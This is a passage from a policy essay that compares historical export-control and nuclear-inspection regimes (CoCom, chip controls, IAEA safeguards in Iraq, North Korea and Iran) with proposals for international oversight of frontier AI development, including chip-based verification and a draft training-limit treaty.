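CoCom had no penalty for governments that exported controlled goods without asking it first. In 1976 an American firm, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because France could supply similar machines, and asked CoCom for an exception. France had exported such presses without consulting CoCom but never admitted it, so CoCom rejected the American request and the United States lost the sale.

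### Submarine propellers

The most famous breach of CoCom's rules began after Soviet spies learned how easily the Americans could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. To make quieter propellers, the Soviet Union bought four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and the computers to run them from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm. Each machine could cut metal along nine axes at once, and CoCom banned sales of machines with three or more. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the companies told their governments they were exporting simpler equipment for a civilian plant in Leningrad.

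| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1981 | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg agree to the sale |
| April 1983 | Toshiba Machine sells four smaller propeller-milling machines, disguised as drilling machines |
| December 1983 | At least two of the nine-axis machines are in place in Leningrad |
| Early to mid-1986 | American intelligence learns of the machines; Washington confronts Japan, which denies the sale |
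| December 1986 | Washington tries again; Japan rejects the charge, using information from Toshiba |
| January 1987 | The United States presents its evidence at a CoCom meeting |
| 22 May 1987 | Japan bars Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year |
| March 1988 | A Japanese court convicts Toshiba Machine and two executives |
| August 1988 | The US Congress passes sanctions against both companies |

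Detection took at least two years from the installation of the first machines, and about five from the contract. Japan imposed its ban roughly a year after the first American approach. The ban cut off spare parts and servicing, but the machines stayed in Leningrad.

CoCom had no chance to veto the sale because neither government submitted the machines actually sold for its review. No inspection uncovered the sale. According to Japanese officials, an employee of the trading firm that had arranged the deal demanded money for his silence in December 1985, then wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had discovered the sale from a series of clues. Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom's rules at the time and later planned to have 80. Norway proposed extending its time limit for prosecuting illegal exports from two years to ten, which was sensible because a sale could stay hidden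 for more than two years.

Arguments over evidence took up much of the following year. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an unnamed CIA officer recalls a senior American defence official who knew Kongsberg and at first insisted that the company had done nothing wrong. Another official wanted the CIA to report only what it could prove in court. A body that warned governments about AI models would face the same demand for proof, especially from a government that relied on a domestic company's account of a model.

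The damage is still disputed, with King's College London citing estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion. Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had French equipment for the purpose, and a Norwegian report named firms in France, West Germany and Italy as suspects in similar sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. If those suspicions were correct, CoCom's members had caught only one part of a larger trade.

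### Chipmaking machines, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, to limit the computing power Chinese companies could use to train frontier models. But Japanese and Dutch companies made some machines that American firms did not, and could supply substitutes for others that American firms could no longer sell. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* explains that the policy's long-term success therefore depended on both countries.

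| Date | Step | Days after the US rules |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | The three governments reportedly reach a deal | 86 to 116 |
| 8 March 2023 | The Dutch trade minister announces new controls | 152 |
| 31 March 2023 | Japan opens its draft rules to public comment | 175 |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan's rules take effect | 289 |
| 1 September 2023 | Dutch exporters start to need licences | 329 |
| January 2024 | The Dutch restrictions take full effect | At least 451 |

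Japan acted nine and a half months after the United States. The Netherlands started requiring licences after almost 11 months and applied its restrictions in full after about 15. Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) describes the decree that introduced the Dutch licence requirement.

The three governments bypassed Wassenaar because Russia could have vetoed any new listing, and has been vetoing them since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Expelling Russia would require a unanimous vote, including Russia's own. Even without a hostile member, adding a technology to the list can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

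Acting outside Wassenaar was legally harder for the Netherlands and Japan than for the United States. American law lets the Commerce Department control items that are not on the Wassenaar list, but EU and Japanese controls are closely tied to it. The Dutch government had to rely on an EU clause that allows national controls for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan departed from its practice of adopting only restrictions found on multilateral lists, according to *Japan’s Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors*. Neither country named China as the target.

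### What China bought in the meantime

China bought heavily before the allies' rules took hold, according to Chinese customs data. It imported $27.4 billion of equipment for making integrated circuits in 2023, 46% more than in 2022, and its purchases of Dutch lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, doubled (Hsiao, in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*). In November 2023 alone, it received 16 of these machines, worth $762.7 million, more than eleven times the value a year earlier (Evertiq, *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*).

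The sources of the equipment changed too. TechNode's *China’s imports of chip making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023) compares each country's share of the market in the third quarters of 2021 and 2023.

| Supplier | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17% | 9% |
| Japan | 32% | 25% |
| Netherlands | About 15% | 30% |

The first country to impose controls lost almost half its share, and the last to do so doubled its share. Chipmaking equipment usually arrives six months to a year after it is ordered. A factory that ordered a Dutch machine on the day of the American announcement could therefore have expected it by October 2023, before the Dutch restrictions applied in full.

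Not all of this was stockpiling, since China's chipmakers were expanding anyway and the customs figures include older types of machine that none of the three governments meant to stop. Imports in a wider customs category rose by only 14% in 2023, to nearly $40 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TrendForce (2024). But the surge in imports of Dutch lithography machines just before the deadline is hard to explain unless buyers were trying to beat it.

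### Matching lists without a vote

More countries adopted national controls in 2024. France introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chips in February, and Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain and Norway adopted their own measures between March and October. In September the United States added an incentive through a new rule covering 24 technologies. The rule let American companies export a given technology without an individual licence to countries with equivalent controls on it. Eleven countries had adopted or announced suitable controls by then. Each government made its own law, so no member of Wassenaar could veto the controls.

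Wassenaar still helped experts settle what to control. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reported in June 2026 that members had used its meetings to discuss controls on quantum computers, chips and 3D printing, which they later adopted nationally or through the EU. Russia could veto controls within Wassenaar, but it could not stop members from adopting them elsewhere. A polycentric regime works best this way, with a shared body supplying the technical detail.

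Separate national laws leave gaps and can drift apart. Goods move freely inside the EU, so a company could send a machine from a member state that controls it to one that doesn't, and export it from there. The leading country can also lose interest. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. In January 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the policy on selling China the Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip, and similar products. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. An ally that had given up sales to match American policy could reasonably question whether it had benefited.

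### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Export controls also have to be enforced at the border. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the difference of more than $3 billion as a sign of smuggling. This evidence is indirect because two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, though seldom by a factor of six.

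Whether smugglers are caught depends on the country where they operate. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over the alleged illegal sale of 130 of the company's advanced servers to Chinese customers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). Many other governments would not have brought such a case. CSIS counts fewer than 40 countries willing to enforce strict export controls and nearly 150 with weak oversight.

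A Chinese company could get around the controls on chips without smuggling by renting chips in another country and using them over the internet. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's computing power for AI.

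American rules had covered part of this since November 2023 by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign data centres of Chinese-owned companies. They did not clearly cover data centres that had Chinese customers but other owners. A new rule closed most of that gap on 19 November 2026, more than four years after the first controls. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

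"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many chips would need a little over six months to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a model or train a modest one, but training a frontier model would normally need a licence. Linked data centres count as one, so splitting a large job between them does not avoid the rule.

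Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. An expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen such an arrangement.

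The American rule applies on allies' territory without their agreement. It continues to apply to the chips after they are resold or put to a different use, so a data centre in Osaka or Rotterdam must comply whatever its own country's law on rental. The Japanese and Dutch rules of 2023 don't cover this because they concern machines for making chips. Applying the American rule abroad is quicker than persuading each ally to legislate, but it depends on operators in dozens of countries telling the truth about their customers, and Toshiba Machine's false paperwork shows that they may not.

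The same rule deleted an unenforced 2025 control category for model weights. The Commerce Department used a private letter to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the American control list now has no entry on models for allies to copy.

### When the slowest supplier sets the pace

If several countries sell interchangeable products, a buyer can keep buying until the last country stops selling. The group therefore responds only as fast as its slowest member. Japan restricted chipmaking equipment 289 days after the United States did, and the Netherlands at least 451 days after. The average delay across the three countries was at least 247 days, but a factory that could use Dutch machines had at least 451 days to buy them.

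The opposite holds if the buyer needs something from every supplier and cannot replace any of it. The first refusal then stops the work, so only the shortest delay matters. Advanced lithography is partly like this, because only a few companies can make the machines. In October 2022, the Dutch government could have closed most of that market by itself, while the United States could not have closed it without the Dutch, however quickly it acted.

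Dangerous AI models are fairly interchangeable. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs only one capable model, so shutting a model down in one country protects the hospital only until a comparable one is available from another. Recently, open-weight models have taken four to seven months to match the hacking skills of closed ones. Japan and the Netherlands, two close allies of the United States, took longer than that to match American export controls on a few dozen types of chipmaking machine.

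Supporters of small coalitions can rightly reply that no treaty would have been faster. The Kyoto Protocol took about ten years to negotiate and bring into force, and Wassenaar might have taken three years over the same machines, or failed because of Russia. The three governments reportedly had a deal within four months, and most of the remaining time went on national procedures such as drafting, public comment and notice periods. Governments could shorten those by enacting the necessary powers in advance. CoCom offers some support for this, since its members had at most 32 days to rule on a proposed sale once an item was on the list.

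The chip coalition also had an easier task than a coalition on AI models would have. It needed only three governments that already trusted one another, and China was the customer. Chinese companies are among the suppliers of powerful AI models, so even if allies quickly agreed on what to withhold, they would still need China to agree.

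## Nuclear inspection: what one central inspectorate finds, and how fast

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna is the closest existing model for a single international body with its own inspectors. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and agree to let the Agency check. In 2024, the Agency carried out over 3,000 field checks at more than 1,300 facilities, according to IAEA (2025).

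These checks, called safeguards, apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use in a state without nuclear weapons. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) only offer a list of facilities, from which the Agency chooses which to inspect. An AI inspectorate with the same rules would have full inspection rights in countries with few frontier developers, but in the United States and China it could inspect only facilities that those governments offered.

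### How inspectors notice missing material

Each state declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Inspectors then check the accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse. The amount missing is the opening stock plus additions, minus removals and closing stock. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and ends with 82 kg, 8 kg is missing.

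A gap like this may come from diversion (taking material for weapons or an unknown purpose) or from imprecise measurement. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, estimates that plants extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel cannot account for 0.5% to 1% of what passes through them. A small plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year would lose track of 4 to 8 kg each year. A plant ten times as large could lose track of 8 kg in little more than a month.

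Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with seals, cameras and dust samples. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record movements between visits. Dust collected from surfaces can contain stray particles that reveal that a plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, says that since 1995 this sampling has dramatically improved the Agency's ability to catch illicit enrichment at declared plants.

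Inspectors usually measure only some of the items. Suppose a store holds 100 drums and the operator has secretly emptied 10. An inspector who opens 20 drums at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives 90% as the "high" detection probability used in planning and 20% as the "low" one. It also gives 5% as the usual limit on the chance of a false alarm.

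These inspections can show that what a declaration lists is accurate, but showing that the declaration is complete is much harder. An inspector who finds all 100 declared drums full has learned nothing about a 101st in an undeclared building. AI testing has the same gap. When AISI tests a model that a developer submits, it can check the developer's claims about that model, but not whether the company has a stronger one in internal use.

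### Setting the deadline by the speed of the danger

The Agency bases its deadlines on the conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. It also defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The quantities and times below are from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the detection goals are from the 2001 edition.

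| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

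The estimates assume the worst case, in which the state has already built and tested secret workshops and has every other part of the bomb ready. Metal then needs only shaping. Irradiated fuel takes longer because the state must first extract the plutonium or uranium, and low-enriched uranium takes longest because it needs further enrichment. The Agency accepts longer detection goals in states where it has concluded that nothing is hidden.

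The goal equals the longest conversion time for the two slower materials, but for metal it is at least three times the conversion time. Cochran finds this puzzling, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. If inspectors come every 30 days and the conversion takes ten, they arrive in time only if the theft happened within the ten days before their visit. The chance of that is one in three if the thief picks a day at random, and zero if the thief knows the schedule and starts the day after a visit. Cochran adds that tight budgets and resistance from member states kept real inspections less frequent than the goals required.

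His other objection matters more for AI. Even a detection goal that matched the conversion time would leave no time to respond, because the inspectors might raise the alarm on the day the last part was finished. The Agency's staff would still have to write a report, its Board of Governors to consider it, and the UN Security Council to act. The assumption that everything else is ready makes the timetable look tighter than it would usually be, but the objection still holds. A detection deadline should equal the time until the dangerous capability can be used, minus the time needed to respond.

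For AI hacking, the equivalent of conversion time is how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. AISI's lower estimate is 122 days, so an authority that wants to give hospitals 90 days to prepare has to detect the capability within 32 days.

### Iraq, North Korea and Natanz

Three famous cases test the Agency's record.

| | Iraq | North Korea | Iran's Natanz plant |
|---|---|---|---|
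| Secret work begins | Early 1980s | By 1989 | About 2001 |
| Discovery | Mid-1991 | Second half of 1992 | 14 August 2002 |
| Who found it | Inspectors with special powers after the Gulf War | The Agency's regular inspectors | An exiled opposition group |
| Board finds a breach | 18 July 1991 | 1 April 1993 | 24 September 2005 |
| Report to the Security Council | July 1991 | April 1993 | 4 February 2006 |

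Iraq had a safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, but they went to the places where Iraq had declared material. Scientists worked on secret enrichment in other buildings on the same site, and Iraq built a large enrichment plant elsewhere. The Agency learned how far the programme had gone only after Iraq lost the 1991 war and the Security Council ordered it to open any site that inspectors named. In August 1990 Iraq had also begun a crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from declared and inspected reactor fuel, but the war interrupted it.

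North Korea was the Agency's clearest success at detection. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, more than six years after it joined the treaty, and inspectors arrived in late May. North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. But the inspectors' samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

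To find out how much plutonium North Korea had produced, the Agency asked in February 1993 to inspect two suspected waste sites that the United States had photographed by satellite. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported the case to the Security Council about ten months after the first inspection. A 1994 deal with the United States froze plutonium production at North Korea's main site for eight years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. No one managed to resolve the discrepancy, which the Agency had found within months.

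Outsiders found the enrichment plant at Natanz before the Agency had inspected it. Under the rule then in force for Iran, a state normally did not have to provide a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran could therefore argue that it was not yet obliged to declare the building, although inspectors later found other breaches. The case reached the Security Council 1,270 days after the exiles' press conference. The delay had some benefit, because for part of that time Iran had suspended enrichment under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany.

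In all three cases, inspectors did best when they could compare a declaration with physical samples. Undeclared sites were usually discovered through war, spies or exiles. This comparison is a little unfair to the Agency, because a list of exposed programmes omits every government that obeyed the rules for fear of exposure. The Agency's glossary calls this deterrent effect essentially impossible to measure.

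### What the Additional Protocol changed

Governments concluded from the Iraq case that auditing declared sites was not enough. According to Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), the most significant changes in safeguards came after 1991. In 1993 the Agency began work on checking whether declarations were complete. It could adopt some measures under its existing powers, such as taking environmental samples in places inspectors could already enter. Others required each state's consent, so in 1997 the Agency's Board approved a model Additional Protocol that states could add to their safeguards agreements.

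A state that applies the IAEA's Additional Protocol must report on uranium mines, research connected with nuclear fuel, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. The Protocol also lets inspectors visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) notes that states must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, which removes one easy way to delay a visit. A secret enrichment plant needs equipment, specialists and uranium, so these reports give inspectors several chances to notice an inconsistency.

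According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had the Protocol in force by 30 June 2025. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that it covered 73% of states without nuclear weapons at the end of 2024. More than a quarter of those states were still not covered 27 years after the Board approved the model.

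Even where the Protocol is in force, the IAEA does not always conclude that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. For 2024 it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Protocol. For another 61, it could reach it only for declared material. The full conclusion therefore covered about 41% of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements.

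### Iran and the loss of access

Iran applied the Protocol from January 2016, under its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. It stopped in February 2021 in response to the American withdrawal, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024*. At the same time it stopped following the newer rule that a state must provide a plant's design as soon as it decides to build the plant. Inspectors continued to visit declared sites until the war of June 2025.

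| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement; Iran declares a new enrichment plant at Isfahan |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks on the day inspectors were due to visit the plant; inspections stop |
| 22 June 2025 | The United States bombs three nuclear facilities |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran suspends cooperation by law |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the Agency agree on procedures for resuming inspections |
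| 20 November 2025 | The Board demands a full account of Iran's uranium; Iran ends the September agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr power station |

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the war began. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The material was a uranium compound, for which the table gives a conversion time of one to three weeks and a detection goal of one month. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, reports that Bushehr was still the only place the Agency had inspected in the quarter before 19 November 2026. By then the Agency had been unable to verify the stockpile for 524 days, more than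 17 times its goal. Iran would probably need more than three weeks to make bomb parts because the attacks damaged its conversion and enrichment plants, but the Agency can't check what equipment survived.

Satellite images have filled only a little of the gap. In February 2026 the Agency noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell what the vehicles carried. It also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

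Iran told the Agency in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, said in November that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the state broadcaster Press TV. The Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, says no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning. Iran's argument is strongest for the bombed sites, where a government expecting further strikes may fear that inspection reports would help the attackers choose targets. It is weaker for the ten declared facilities outside Bushehr that the June 2025 attacks did not affect.

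No single government can veto a decision by the Agency's 35-member Board. Its resolution of 10 June 2026, also entitled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. It demanded full information and access without delay, and put off deciding when to send the Security Council a formal report on the breach found 363 days earlier. In its September statement to the Board, published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain complained that Iran had since allowed no access to any nuclear facility.

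Pressure can also make matters worse. After the IAEA Board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. A government with a large lead in AI could likewise speed up its work if an AI inspectorate publicly accused it.

The Agency still has one advantage over the AI testers, which is that its rules treat a refusal of access as a warning sign in itself. Iran's silence therefore leads to quarterly reports and public votes, whereas nobody broke a rule when AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1.

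### Counting chips instead of kilograms

Several proposals for an AI agency take the IAEA as their model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the usual objections to the comparison. AI has many civilian uses, private companies develop much of it, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. It is also digital and hard to detect.

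The last objection is the most serious for the Agency's methods. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the stock 8 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the developer with every file, so an account of the stock would still balance. There is also no significant quantity for a model. The danger of 25 kg of uranium-235 follows from physics and stays the same from year to year, whereas testers can learn what a model can do only by experiment, and better prompts or tools may change the result. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is the nearest equivalent, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

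The best reply is that inspectors could count equipment instead of models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Judged by electricity use, AI training may even be easier to find than secret enrichment. Cochran's paper cites an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of weapons-usable uranium a year would need less than 100 kilowatts and about 500 square metres. The 760 H100 chips that could reach the EU threshold in about six months would draw over 500 kilowatts at full power, before cooling, and the largest models need far more chips.

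Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out what such inspection would involve. They divide the task much as the Agency does. Inspectors would check that declared computing was used as claimed and that the resulting models passed the required tests. They would also check that known data centres had no unexplained activity and that nobody was hiding others. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this:

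- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of use, such as electrical power
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They argue that any one of these methods, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. That is optimistic, and they acknowledge that determined states could probably evade the technical methods until much more research is done. The three methods that rely on people need less preparation, and sources of this kind exposed Natanz.

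Counting chips still leaves two large gaps. Baker and colleagues cover only the use of thousands of chips for months, but a finished model needs far fewer to run, so an inspectorate that watched every large data centre could still miss a criminal using a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro. The count would also start from an incomplete inventory, because smugglers have already moved chips into China and many Chinese companies rent chips abroad. In the Agency's terms, a country's declaration could be correct about every registered data centre without being complete.

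Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on more modest grounds, as a way to supply concepts, show what is likely to fail and make ambitious proposals respectable. AI need not closely resemble uranium for the comparison to be useful in these ways. The concept of completeness, for example, shows what AISI's tests leave out. But a comparison useful mainly for its warnings is weak evidence that a similar agency would work for AI.

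Some of those warnings are political. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activity, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the 1970 treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. Another work proposes that rival powers deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects. Iran's experience suggests that such threats would conflict with inspection, because a government that expects an attack on its data centres has a strong reason to hide them.

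## Proposals for a single agency and for a stronger network

Researchers have proposed both international bodies that would inspect AI development and networks that would share warnings without a central inspectorate. The two kinds of proposal overlap, since in most of them national bodies would do much of the testing. They differ mainly in whether anyone abroad could check that work or force a response.

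### Three designs for an agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards and eventually audit data centres. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes an organisation that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. The most drastic plan is a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

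| | Agency (Belfield) | Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would detect a danger | National institutes, later also the agency's auditors | National regulators | Inspectors at the training site and a technical body |
| Who would hear of it | Other institutes and the agency | The national regulator first | The technical body, the United States and China |
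| Who could act | National regulators and chip-exporting countries | National regulators and trading partners | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Cost in sovereignty | Outside audits of the largest data centres | Outside checks on the national regulator | Foreign approval of training runs and limits on research |
| Time | Years or decades | Six months to agree on a structure, longer for standards | 120 days to bring chips under monitoring, once the treaty is in force |

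Belfield's agency would grow in five phases. National institutes would first test new models, then build secure ways to share results and other information, such as when a company plans to start training. Governments would turn the methods that work into common standards at AI summits, and the agency would begin to check whether companies follow them, at first by comparing companies' published policies with independent findings. Auditors would enter the largest data centres only in the last phase, when they might open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. By December 2026 governments had done much of the first phase and some of the second, but the Network of AI safety institutes still had no common threshold for a dangerous capability.

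The agency is one of four institutions in the plan. National rules would require companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it and to let independent testers examine it before release. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries that export advanced chips would refuse to sell them in large quantities to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. The United States, its allies and private companies would also train frontier models together in secure facilities. As partners in the project, allied governments would no longer have to ask a foreign company for access, as AISI does now.

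Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. An agency without China would not have seen Kimi K3.1 Pro any earlier than AISI did. Belfield's answer to China's absence is that chips go out of date so quickly that a country cut off from new ones cannot compete for long. This argument looked stronger in 2024 than it does now. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro while American controls were in force, and smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably provide almost half of China's computing power for AI.

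Inspections would also come late. The IAEA took about 13 years from its founding to agree on a model inspection agreement. On the same timetable, an AI agency founded in 2027 would have one around 2040. Belfield accepts that the institutions may take decades but argues that each phase is useful without the next. This is true of the early phases, which consist mostly of things a network can do.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

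Trager and colleagues borrow their design from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies check whether countries enforce common standards. Their International AI Organization would examine national regulators rather than companies. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

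The organisation could make such bans a condition of certification. Countries are normally tempted to leave sanctions to others because imposing them costs money. Under this condition, every member's law would already contain the ban, so members would have to act together to avoid enforcing it.

Countries with frontier companies would have to concede less under this design than under an inspectorate, because foreign officials would not need to see a company's models or code. National regulators could also respond to a violation without waiting for an international vote. But other countries would have to trust each regulator to be honest about particular models. If American testers found a dangerous capability and kept it secret, the organisation might not find out unless its standards required members to warn each other and it had some way to check that they did.

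The threat of lost trade is also much weaker against the countries that matter most. Members could exclude a small country that tolerated reckless developers without losing much trade, but excluding the United States would mean giving up a large share of the world's software. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and expanding. That would help if the group included the United States, but otherwise the members would mostly be regulating one another.

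They wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. That timetable has been partly tested. The Seoul summit came a little over six months after the Bletchley summit and produced only a statement of intent to develop a network.

### A treaty that stops the training

Scher and colleagues want to prevent dangerous models from existing, so their proposed treaty limits training. They would prefer to base the limits on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they base them on the number of operations used in training.

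| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of older models, over 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For a run in the middle band, the developer would submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would then both have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. Any cluster with the computing power of more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips running at half their top speed would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating with a small unmonitored cluster would be slow.

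A Coalition Technical Body would monitor the runs and could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee it, and either country could veto its decisions. Either country could also refuse to let a run in the middle band start, but once the run had begun, either could keep it going by vetoing a pause. A government that suspected its rival's model was dangerous would therefore have the most power to stop it before there was anything to test.

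Other countries would have little say. The technical body would share information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing, and the Council would choose which other members to invite to its discussions. Countries such as Australia and Kenya would gain protection if the ban held, but the draft gives them no right to the same information.

The treaty would also restrict research. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, two years from now 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to check that nobody was working on forbidden methods. This may be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but it would be much more intrusive than a safety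 test.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would create powers that governments could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt. The treaty goes far beyond what a government would need for early warning of hacking ability. It also could not stop people from using models they had already downloaded, though it would limit further training of those models.

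### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

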